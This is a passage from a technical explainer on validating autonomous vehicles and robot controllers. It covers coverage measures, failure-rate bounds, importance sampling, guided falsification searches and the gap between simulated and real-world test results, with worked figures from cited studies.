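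*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread over the space. It considers every box that starts at the lower corner of the space, compares the box's share of the tests with its share of the volume, and takes the largest difference. Coverage is 1 minus this difference. With four tests at 30, 50, 70 and 90 m, the two shares never differ by more than 12.5 percentage points, so coverage is 87.5%. If the tests are at 30, 32, 34 and 36 m, the box from 20 to 36 m contains all of them but only a fifth of the space, so coverage is 20%.

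The measure is higher when runs are spread more evenly, and four runs can score 87.5% no matter how narrow the failing region is. It is lower when a search concentrates on the most dangerous scenarios, as a good search should. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues write in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems* that there is no efficient way to compute the measure exactly, so they divide the space into boxes and calculate upper and lower bounds.

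### Covering behaviour instead of inputs

Evenly spread inputs can still produce similar behaviour. For example, a thousand different throttle settings may all leave a car in third gear. Some testers therefore measure coverage over the states the system reaches, such as its speed and position.

A search can reach every state and still miss a violation if the rule concerns a sequence of events. Ernst and Fejlek give the example of a quantity that starts at 0 and can rise or fall by at most 1 per second for 30 seconds. The rule is that if it ever exceeds 6, it must never fall below −6. A rapidly exploring random tree soon has branches that rise past 6 and others that fall past −6. But the tree tends to grow into empty areas, so it is unlikely to cross the area it has already filled and produce a run that does both. Ernst and Fejlek's method compares whole runs instead of single states, so it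 keeps searching for new ways to pass through states it has already reached.

Another difficulty with state coverage is that many states may be unreachable. No scenario makes a car do 200 km/h in first gear, so coverage of all combinations of speed and gear can never reach 100%. For this case, Corso and colleagues describe a stopping rule in which the tester tracks *growth*, the increase in coverage per added run, and stops when it drops below a threshold. Low growth may mean that the search has covered every reachable state, or that it can no longer find the ones that remain.

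For ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code the tests run. The strictest common measure, *modified condition/decision coverage*, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "(a and b) or c", four of the eight combinations of true and false are enough. Lidén Eddeland notes that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, highly recommends this measure for the most safety-critical software. But it doesn't apply to the physical part of the system, and it reveals little about a neural network, which typically executes the same arithmetic for every image.

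*Neuron coverage* is meant to fill this gap. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test. A single image can cover a neuron, regardless of what the other neurons output or whether the network classified the image correctly. But the network's output depends on all the neurons together, and a thousand neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, so a test set can cover every neuron while producing almost none of the patterns.

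A coverage figure would be most useful if it predicted how many faults remain, but there is little evidence that it does. Dreossi and colleagues used coverage and the robustness score together to guide a tree search, and on some problems it found failures better than the tool S-TaLiRo, which uses only the score. This suggests that spreading out tests helps a search find failures, but it doesn't establish that a system tested to 90% coverage has fewer faults left than one tested to 60%. To establish that, researchers would have to check, on systems with known faults, whether test sets with higher coverage find more of the faults than lower-coverage sets of the same size.

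### What failure-free runs prove

Random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate. The chance that N independent runs all pass, given earlier as (1 − p)ᴺ, is close to e^(−pN) when the failure rate p is small, and this is about 5% when pN is 3. If the failure rate were above 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so after N failure-free runs a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. For 4,000 runs, the limit is 0.075%, or about one failure in 1,333 runs.

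Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to derive a different limit, in which the chance of seeing no failures is at most 2e^(−2Np²). This limit is valid but much looser, because the inequality isn't designed for rare events. For 4,000 runs it gives 2.1% instead of 0.075%. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester would need 184 million failure-free runs by this formula, but only 30,000 by the 3/N rule.

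The 3/N rule requires independent runs that all test the same version of the system, on scenarios drawn from the operating distribution. If the tester instead draws scenarios evenly from the scenario space, the rule bounds only the share of that space where the system fails. A single failure raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

Even when the conditions hold, the amount of testing required can be impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that considers one accident bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/N rule, it would need 300 million accident-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its car is worth deploying.

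### Why runs from a guided search don't qualify

A guided search chooses each scenario using the scores of earlier ones, so its runs are neither independent nor representative of real use. The 3/N limit can be too low even though the search is designed to find failures, because the search can miss failures in regions where the score doesn't lead it.

The two-input system described earlier fails in 1% of its scenario space, and its score leads a guided search away from that region. A guided search of up to 1,000 runs found no failures in 17 of 20 attempts. A tester who applied the 3/N rule to one of those 17 would wrongly conclude that less than 0.3% of the space fails. With 1,000 random runs, the chance of making this mistake is 0.004%.

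A tester can still use both methods by running the guided search first and then drawing a separate set of random scenarios. Only the random set counts towards N.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than putting a limit on it. With N random runs and a small failure rate p, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. An error of 5% therefore requires 400 failures, which takes 4 million runs if the system fails once in 10,000.

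*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making failures more common in the tests and then correcting for it. Let p(x) now be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the tests. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)I(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

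failure rate = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x).

The probability of failure in real use is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x) over scenarios drawn from q, where p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use, q(x) is its probability in testing, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. To estimate it, the tester runs N scenarios drawn from q, adds up the weights p(x)/q(x) of those that fail, and divides by N. If a scenario occurs once in a million real trips but once in a thousand tests, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

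Suppose the tester finds a q under which half the runs fail and every failure has the same weight. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, that weight must be 0.0002, since half of it is 0.0001. The estimate then varies only with the number of runs that fail, as in coin tosses. Its relative error after N runs is 1/√N, so 400 runs are enough for 5%, instead of 4 million.

The best q would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Every run would then fail with a weight equal to the failure rate, so a single run would give that rate exactly. But constructing this q requires knowing which scenarios fail and how often they occur, so practical methods, such as the weighted version of the cross-entropy method, approximate it.

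### Failures that the tests miss

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q can produce every failing scenario that occurs in real use. Suppose the failure rate of one in 10,000 has two sources. Cars cutting in cause 6 failures per 100,000 runs, and low sun causes 4. If a search finds only the cut-ins and the tester builds q from them, 400 runs will give an estimate close to 6 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 5%. More runs will shrink the apparent error, but the estimate will stay 40% too low.

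Allowing q to produce the low-sun failures very rarely isn't much better. Suppose one test in 10,000 is such a failure. Each has a weight of 0.00004/0.0001 = 0.4, compared with about 0.0001 for a cut-in. In 96% of sets of 400 runs, none appears and the estimate is about 40% too low. In the other 4%, the estimate is more than ten times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester normally has only one set, which will probably give too low an estimate.

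Corso and colleagues recommend watching for large weights, which are a sign of a poor q, and describe combining the estimate with one from plain random runs. Both methods help when the neglected failures appear. In the 96% of cases where none appears, none of the weights looks too large, and 400 plain runs would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs 4 times in 100,000.

### Learning from weaker versions

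Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried these methods on two trained agents. One drives a car in a racing simulator and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a simulated humanoid and fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 m. The humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes, and training it took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so seeing enough failures to learn where it was weak would have taken longer than training it.

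They solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the agents fell or crashed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from each starting condition, such as a track shape or a standing pose. To look for a failure, the program draws 1,000 random starts for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs only the one with the highest predicted probability.

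To estimate the failure rate, the program draws starts from the operating distribution and keeps each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. For example, it keeps 10% of the starts with a predicted chance of 1%, and 1% of those with a predicted chance of 0.01%. It then weights each failure to make up for the starts it discarded.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
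|---|---|---|
| **To find one failure (median of five agents)** | | |
| Random sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| With the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| **To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% probability** | | |
| Random sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| With the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The second reduction is smaller because estimating the rate requires sampling all the weak spots in proportion, while finding a failure requires only one. The method also assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, the estimated rate will often be too low.

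They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at regular intervals during training. In the random tests, 36 of the 50 never failed, so a tester would have had no basis for choosing among those 36. In much longer tests of 160,000 episodes each, all but two of the 50 failed at least once. The version the researchers picked using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one they would have picked using random testing. Taking the last version would not have worked, because reliability rose and fell during training.

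### Adversarial traffic with corrected weights

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to road traffic, where every nearby vehicle makes a new choice every tenth of a second. In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The program records how much it changed the probability of each manoeuvre and uses this to weight any crash that follows.

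Training the network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in traffic is relevant to a crash. *Dense* reinforcement learning addresses this by removing every moment when no crash is possible in the near future and joining up the rest. In a simpler task, where a network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

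The main simulation used 400 m drives on a two-lane motorway. In ordinary traffic, the tested car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million drives. In the adversarial traffic, it crashed in 3.21 of every thousand, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate. Reaching the same precision took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in adversarial traffic. The same adversarial traffic also reduced the number of drives needed about a thousandfold for a second driving model that it hadn't been trained against.

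This study also includes an example of the underestimate described above. In one version, the network learned from traffic it generated itself. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate from the trained network's traffic was too low. The network had probably concentrated on the crashes it already knew how to cause. In the successful version, the training traffic followed a fixed policy, so it continued to include other kinds of crash. Feng and colleagues could detect the error only because they had also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, a check that isn't available to testers who use importance sampling to avoid running so many simulations.

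### Searches that come with guarantees

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes a search whose results cover the whole scenario space, even if it finds no failure. The search divides the space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the scores in each. It classifies a box as safe if even the lowest plausible score there is positive, and as failing if even the highest plausible score is negative. It divides the remaining boxes into smaller ones and runs more scenarios in them until every box is classified, the boxes are too small to divide, or the budget runs out.

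In the braking example, the car fails on a dry road at distances below 35 m. If each cut halves a box, the program would first split the 20–100 m range at 60 m and classify the upper half as safe. It would then classify 40–60 m as safe and 20–30 m as failing, leaving only 30–40 m undecided. These classifications put the failing share of the range between 12.5% and 25%, and the true figure is 18.75%.

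The method assumes that the same scenario always gives the same result, that each parameter has a fixed range, and that the score changes smoothly within small regions. Its conclusions also depend on the Gaussian processes giving realistic uncertainties. The program may classify a box as safe if all the tested points in it score high, even if a narrow failure lies between them. It keeps running some scenarios in classified boxes and can reclassify them, but most of those runs go where the model already indicates a possible failure. The number of boxes also limits the method, since halving the range of each of 20 parameters once produces about a million boxes.

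Part-X can also analyse runs from another search. It divides the scenario space using only those runs and marks any box that contains too few as undecided. Testers can therefore use it to interpret a guided search, which they cannot do with the 3/N rule, but the result is a share of the scenario space, not a failure rate in real use.

*Conformal* methods replace the assumptions about the model with a check on its past errors. Suppose a tester compares a model's predicted scores with the real scores from 19 new random runs, and in the worst run the real score is 3 m below the prediction. The next random run's shortfall is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds 3 m is at most 5%. This holds however crude the model is. Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses this idea to estimate the highest and lowest scores in each region, then discards,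 keeps or splits the region. The guarantee applies to runs drawn in the same way as the 19, so the tester must specify the sampling distribution in advance. It is also an average over all scenarios, so the predictions may be much worse in the rare ones that matter most.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, trained policies to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a small drone, and checked them with a statistical test after each round of training. Their program draws independent scenarios from a stated distribution of starting positions and disturbances. If a run breaks a constraint or performs too badly, the program adds it to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test from zero. A policy that passes has a failure rate of at most 1% on that distribution, with 99% confidence. Passing requires 459 consecutive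 failure-free runs, by the same arithmetic as the 3/N rule.

When a policy passes, the program widens the range of starting positions and starts again. The final range was 6 times larger for the cart and 224 times larger for the drone than the range the researchers could prove safe using a simplified model of each system. The guarantee for the wider range is weaker, because it allows a failure rate of just under 1%, which few people would accept in an aircraft.

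Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. Each unsafe version has up to a 1% chance of passing by luck, so if a tester tests 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 18%. To keep the overall chance at 1%, the tester could limit each version's chance of passing by luck to 0.05%, which would raise the requirement from 459 to 757 failure-free runs.

### Factors missing from the scenario space

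Every figure so far applies only to the scenarios that the tester allowed. TaxiNet's scenario space had no snow, no dirt on the camera and no other aircraft, so even complete coverage of its six parameters would have revealed nothing about how those conditions affect the system. VerifAI would not have found that an orange car hid the traffic cones if nobody had made the car's colour a parameter.

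Adding a parameter can lower a coverage figure even if the system hasn't changed. A seventh parameter with ten steps turns the million cells into ten million, so 4,000 runs reach 0.04% of them instead of 0.4%. A team that wants to report high coverage therefore has a reason to leave parameters out.

The operating distribution can have similar gaps. Feng and colleagues took theirs from recorded driving, and a manoeuvre that nobody made in the recordings may have a probability of zero in the model. Importance sampling can't correct this, because the manoeuvre's weight would also be zero. Errors in the simulator add further uncertainty, which more simulated runs can't reduce.

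### Starting again after retraining

A failure-free test result applies only to the version tested. Retraining can make a network fail in scenarios it used to handle well, as happened when TaxiNet was retrained on extra intersection images. So 30,000 failure-free runs on the old version put no upper bound on the new version's failure rate.

Rerunning old counterexamples can also miss failures. Uesato and colleagues tested each agent from the starting conditions that had made it fail during training. One of the five humanoids no longer failed from any of these, but it still failed from other positions. It had learned to handle the particular cases in its training but still had the underlying weakness.

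In the squeezeDet study, Dreossi and colleagues suggest that longer searches give some assurance, which is partly right. If a search tests random images one after another, the average time to find a failure is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a search that takes four times as long suggests a rate about a quarter as high. This applies only to images that the generator can produce. A guided search may also take longer because its score no longer leads to the remaining failures.

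Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 new random runs without a failure for each version, or 300,000 for ten versions. A guided search can reject most bad versions with far fewer runs, so it makes sense to save the random tests for a version in which the search no longer finds failures.

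## Whether simulated failures happen in reality

Almost every failure described so far happened in a simulator, and a simulator can be wrong in two ways. It can produce a failure that the real system would not have, for instance because a poorly rendered pedestrian confuses the camera network. It can also miss a failure that the real system would have, perhaps because it doesn't simulate sun glare on the camera. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these errors *false alarms* and *false confidence*.

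False alarms waste engineers' time, and in training they teach the policy to avoid dangers that don't exist. If simulated tyres grip less than real ones, a policy trained on the resulting crashes will brake earlier than it needs to. False confidence is more dangerous, because a failure that the simulator can't produce never enters the error table or the training pool, and failure-free runs put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. Testers can detect a false alarm by repeating the simulated failure with a real vehicle, but to detect false confidence they have to repeat scenarios that the system passed, and there are usually far more of those.

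### The GoMentum track study

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated both kinds of scenario at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They recorded part of the site with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and turned the recordings into a digital copy of its streets for the LGSVL simulator. Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, drove both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

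In the test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road at 1 m/s, hesitated and then walked on. Three numbers varied: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The safety property required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side is 0.95 m from it, so a pedestrian 2 m from the centre could be touching the bumper or standing about a metre from the door.

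The team used Scenic and VerifAI to run 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% of them violated the property. They chose seven to repeat on the track. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but their parameters were close to those of failed tests. S1 and S2 had passed, as had the tests with similar parameters. F1 and F2 came from the same cluster of unsafe scenarios, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce the others, in which the pedestrian started walking late.

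On the track, a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. The table shows the smallest distance in each run, with unsafe track runs in bold.

| Test | Simulation (m) | Track runs (m) |
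|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | **2.06** (collision), **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | **2.44**, 3.24, **1.58**, **2.24** |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | **1.94**, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 other runs were safe (93.3%). With so few runs, both percentages are very uncertain. If the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs would be about 24% to 91%. The real uncertainty is larger because the eight runs repeat only two scenarios with similar parameters.

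The simulator's results were still informative about what happened on the track. If the two had been unrelated, there would have been about a 0.9% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight.

Among the scenarios that passed in simulation, one unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.2% and 32%. Even a low rate matters, because most scenarios pass. Suppose 2% of 10,000 scenarios fail in simulation, and five-eighths of those and one-fifteenth of the rest are unsafe in reality. The simulator would correctly flag 125 unsafe scenarios and miss about 650. The real number missed is probably lower, since the one unsafe run came from a scenario chosen for its closeness to failures.

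That scenario, M3, had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven, so a tester who looked only at its score would have considered it one of the safest. The team classed it as marginal because scenarios with similar parameters had failed, and in this case those failures were a better warning than the score.

### Measuring the gap

Some of the differences arose because a person triggered the dummy by hand on the track. To account for this, the team simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's trajectories using two measures.

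The *Skorokhod distance* is the worst mismatch between two trajectories in position or timing, after allowing one to run slightly ahead of the other. It is 1 if two otherwise identical trajectories are 1 m apart at a single moment, or if one is 1 second late throughout. *Dynamic time warping* also aligns the timing but averages the gap in position over the whole run. The result is close to 0 if the trajectories are 1 m apart at a single moment, and 1 if they are 1 m apart throughout.

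| Average distance, range over four track runs | Track to simulation | Between identical simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Skorokhod | 5.1–10.9 | 1.1–3.7 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.9–1.4 | 0.2–0.4 |

The simulated car was typically about a metre from the real one, but at the worst moment the mismatch was 5 to 11 metres or seconds. As in the braking example, a simulated pass can guarantee a real one only if its margin exceeds the worst mismatch. The largest simulated margin in the seven tests was 3.45 m. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was good enough to find useful track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

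They identified a few reasons for the mismatch. Apollo would not drive from the car's exact starting position in the simulator, so they had to move it slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. The five repeats differed despite identical settings. LGSVL is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

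The team then replayed the track recordings to see what Apollo had detected, predicted and planned. They attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

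The two unsafe track runs of F1 had different causes, one in perception and the other in planning. A simulated failure can therefore recur on the track for a different reason. The team diagnosed only the track runs, so the study doesn't show whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons as the real one. If the reasons differed, training on the simulated failure might not fix the real fault.

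### Finding the part that is wrong

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated errors in the simulated sensors from errors in the simulated motion. Using a small model car on indoor tracks, they tested Dave-2, a camera-based steering network, and a conventional system that finds obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them.

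Two further set-ups fell between full simulation and reality. In one, the real car drove on the real floor but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called *mixed reality*, the program inserted virtual objects into the data from the car's real sensors. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
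|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm, and the other two show false confidence. In the easier tests, both systems passed in every set-up. The groups are small, but a change from five failures in five runs to none in five is very unlikely to be due to chance.

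Simulated motion was also inaccurate. For example, the simulated car's turning radius in left turns was 45% too small. But using a real car on a real floor did not correct the verdicts as long as the sensor data was simulated. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lidar system the obstacles' true positions, it stopped failing in reality too. The *Fréchet distance* between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This measure matches two paths point by point in order and takes the largest remaining gap.

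Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in all three tests, but it needs a real car and a safe place to drive it, and it can't run faster than real time. This makes it better for checking a few dozen results of a search than for searching thousands of scenarios.

Few studies connect a simulator's errors to its test results in this way. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the images look can't show whether the remaining differences from reality would turn a pass into a failure.

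### Simulations that do not repeat

The same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next, even in the same simulator. Software engineers call such tests *flaky*. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated random tests in five set-ups using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the safety rule, between 1% and 74% of the tests passed on some runs and failed on others. The rate was lowest in a set-up that checked only whether the car stayed in its lane.

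Some of these changes look realistic. In one test, the car avoided a cyclist on one run and hit the cyclist on another. In a different test, the car drove normally on one run, but on another it left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they ran each test several times and kept the worst result than when they ran it once. Some increase was inevitable because each test had more chances to fail.

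In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each. Results differed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). That figure includes scenarios in which only the number of violations changed, so fewer may have switched between pass and fail. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, results differed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, but the driving system and the scenarios were also different.

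In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs began to diverge within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. Small differences can then grow. In one scenario, another car caused a severe crash when it pulled ahead before cutting in, but the collision was milder in runs where it was still behind. Results for red lights and stop signs hardly varied, but the number of collisions with other vehicles varied more, and falsification searches usually look for these collisions.

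*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible sources of flaky test results besides the simulator: fluctuations in a neural network's computing time, delays in communication between programs, and robot policies that generate their actions partly at random.

Flaky results can make a repair look successful when nothing has changed. If a counterexample causes a failure in half of its runs, an unchanged system will pass a single run 50% of the time and five runs in a row about 3% of the time. Testers should therefore run each counterexample several times before and after retraining, and record the share of runs that fail.

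In the five track runs of M2, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m, so removing all variation from a simulator would not make it more realistic. A tester who wants such variation can add it deliberately and record the random seeds so that every run is repeatable.

### Simulators that disagree

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping network on the same 70 m road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. They then built a search that runs every scenario in two simulators and favours scenarios that cause failures in both.

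On average, other simulators confirmed 70% of the failures that this search found, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. So more than half of the single-simulator failures depended on which simulator the tester chose. An older method, which runs two separate searches and then combines their results, reached 65%.

Requiring simulators to agree removes failures that occur in only one of them, but the remaining failures may still be false alarms if the simulators share a flaw, such as unrealistic lighting. It can also increase false confidence, because the search gives low priority to failures from a real weakness that only one simulator reproduces. SparseDrive's improvement on NeuroNCAP, described earlier, can also show only agreement between simulators, since neither its training attacks nor the benchmark involved a real car.

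### Simulators built from recordings

*Gaussian splatting*, a common way to reconstruct a street from recorded images, represents the street as a very large number of coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the original camera positions match the recorded ones. *Apollo World* (2026) uses one such model to produce both camera images and lidar measurements, and combines several drives through the same streets so that the tested car can travel continuously within the modelled area.

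Reconstructed images degrade as the car strays from the recorded route. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable Surround-View Video World Model for Long-Horizon Autonomous Driving* that the scene tears and fragments appear to float in the air. A falsification search tends to take the car off the recorded route, since a car that swerves or leaves its lane departs from it.

*DecoupleGS* measures how reconstructed images change the plans of the driving network UniAD. UniAD's planned paths were on average 0.76 m from the recorded ones with real images, and 0.82 to 1.15 m away with images from four simulators, including DecoupleGS. The shortest time to a collision fell from 3.5 seconds with real images to between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds with rendered ones. All four simulators made UniAD look slightly more dangerous, which would tend to cause false alarms. The test was open-loop, so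 errors could not build up.

Closed-loop results are harder to compare with reality because the same policy must also be run on a real road. *Instant NuRec* (2026) instead compares a fast reconstruction method with a slower one, running five policy configurations six times in each of 140 scenes. The configurations ranked in the same order with both methods. This supports replacing the slow method with the fast one, but the ranking on real roads could still be different.

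### Learned video models

A neural network that generates video can draw views that no camera recorded, but it may put objects in the wrong places. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using a conventional simulator to move the traffic and work out where lane markings and vehicle outlines should appear in each of seven cameras. The network then fills in the realistic detail.

The average error in the car's own trajectory was still 4.90 m in the model's high-quality mode and 7.02 m in its real-time mode. Both are well above a safety distance of 2.5 m. A monitor can avoid these errors by measuring distances in the conventional simulator, but the tested car bases its decisions on the images.

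Comparisons with real performance are more common for robot arms. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests a video model on six robot policies, each with 90 real attempts. The model predicted the video of each attempt from its first image and the actions the robot had taken. A language model then judged whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

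Such a correlation helps a developer choose between policies, but it can be high even when the model misses many failures. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts, and a model predicts success rates of 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is 1, but the model predicts only half of each policy's failures.

Several studies have found models that make tasks look too easy. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were for the real robot. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

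The judge can add errors of its own. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checks its judge on 48 videos of real robots, half of them failures. The judge labeled six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes. Some of the video models also ranked two policies in the wrong order when they generated images with fewer computing steps.

Engineers use the failing runs from a falsification search for diagnosis and training, so simulated failures should match real ones in how and when they happen, not just in how often. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares how and when policies fail in seven video models with what happens in conventional simulators and on a real humanoid robot. In one example, the robot actually failed while putting an object down, but the model showed it failing while carrying the object. In another, moving a basket made the policy fail, but the model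 still predicted success. Even the model that tracked success rates best made such errors. Training on these simulated failures could therefore teach a robot to carry objects more carefully when its real problem is putting them down.

### From simulator to robot

Simulated failures are easier to check on laboratory robots than on cars, because a robot's fall rarely endangers anyone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for sequences of small disturbances that would make a four-legged robot's walking controller fail. Even controllers that had seemed very robust failed badly. The researchers tested their method in simulation and on a real robot, and showed how to use the failures to make the controller more robust.

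Curcio and colleagues ran their policies on a real cart with a pole and a real drone. They trained one version of each policy with small random errors in its observations and actions, and another without. Both versions of the cart policy passed the statistical test in simulation, with almost the same worst results.

On the real cart, the version trained with random errors settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the other took 14 to 19 seconds. An early cart policy trained without random errors had also passed the test, on a narrower range of starting positions, but it failed to stabilise the real cart. The statistical test bounds a policy's failure rate only in the simulated physics, so a policy that passes can still be slow to settle or fail on the real cart.

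The drone results were similar. In a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, the two learned policies performed about as well as a conventional controller based on a simplified model of the drone. On the real drone, the policy trained with random errors followed its route most accurately, both in still air and in wind from a powerful fan. The conventional controller failed when the fan was on.

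Curcio and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a large verified range of starting positions to work on real hardware. The results for their early and final policies are consistent with this, but the final policies had also received more training. The hardware tests didn't include a policy trained on random scenarios with the same errors in its observations and actions, so they don't show how much the counterexamples contributed.

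## How the loop differs from a fixed test suite

A *fixed test suite* is a set of tests chosen in advance and kept the same for every system and version. Because the tests weren't chosen with a particular system in mind, a buyer or regulator can compare two systems' results directly. A falsification search picks its tests based on how the current system performed on earlier ones, and it can find faults that a fixed suite misses. For example, a search found faults in squeezeDet, which had scored over 98% on its ordinary test images. But the number of failures found depends on the search as well as the system, so it isn't enough on its own to compare systems.

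Corso and colleagues say that estimating the probability of failure is important for acceptance and certification. Neither the loop nor a fixed test suite provides that estimate unless its tests follow the distribution of conditions the system meets in operation, and most fixed suites don't follow it.

### Consumer tests

The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, a European car-rating organisation, sets out tests for automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The test situations include a pedestrian stepping out from the kerb, a stationary car ahead and a motorcycle crossing at a junction. Each situation has a grid, the same for every car, that combines the tested car's speed with, for example, the point of impact or the other vehicle's speed.

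The manufacturer predicts a result for every cell of every grid, and the laboratory checks a random selection on a track. It runs three to five tests from the standard part of each grid and two from a harder, extended part, skipping cells where the manufacturer predicted the worst result. This adds up to about 130 track tests across all situations. Head-on collisions are too risky for the track, so the manufacturer supplies simulations or its own test data for those.

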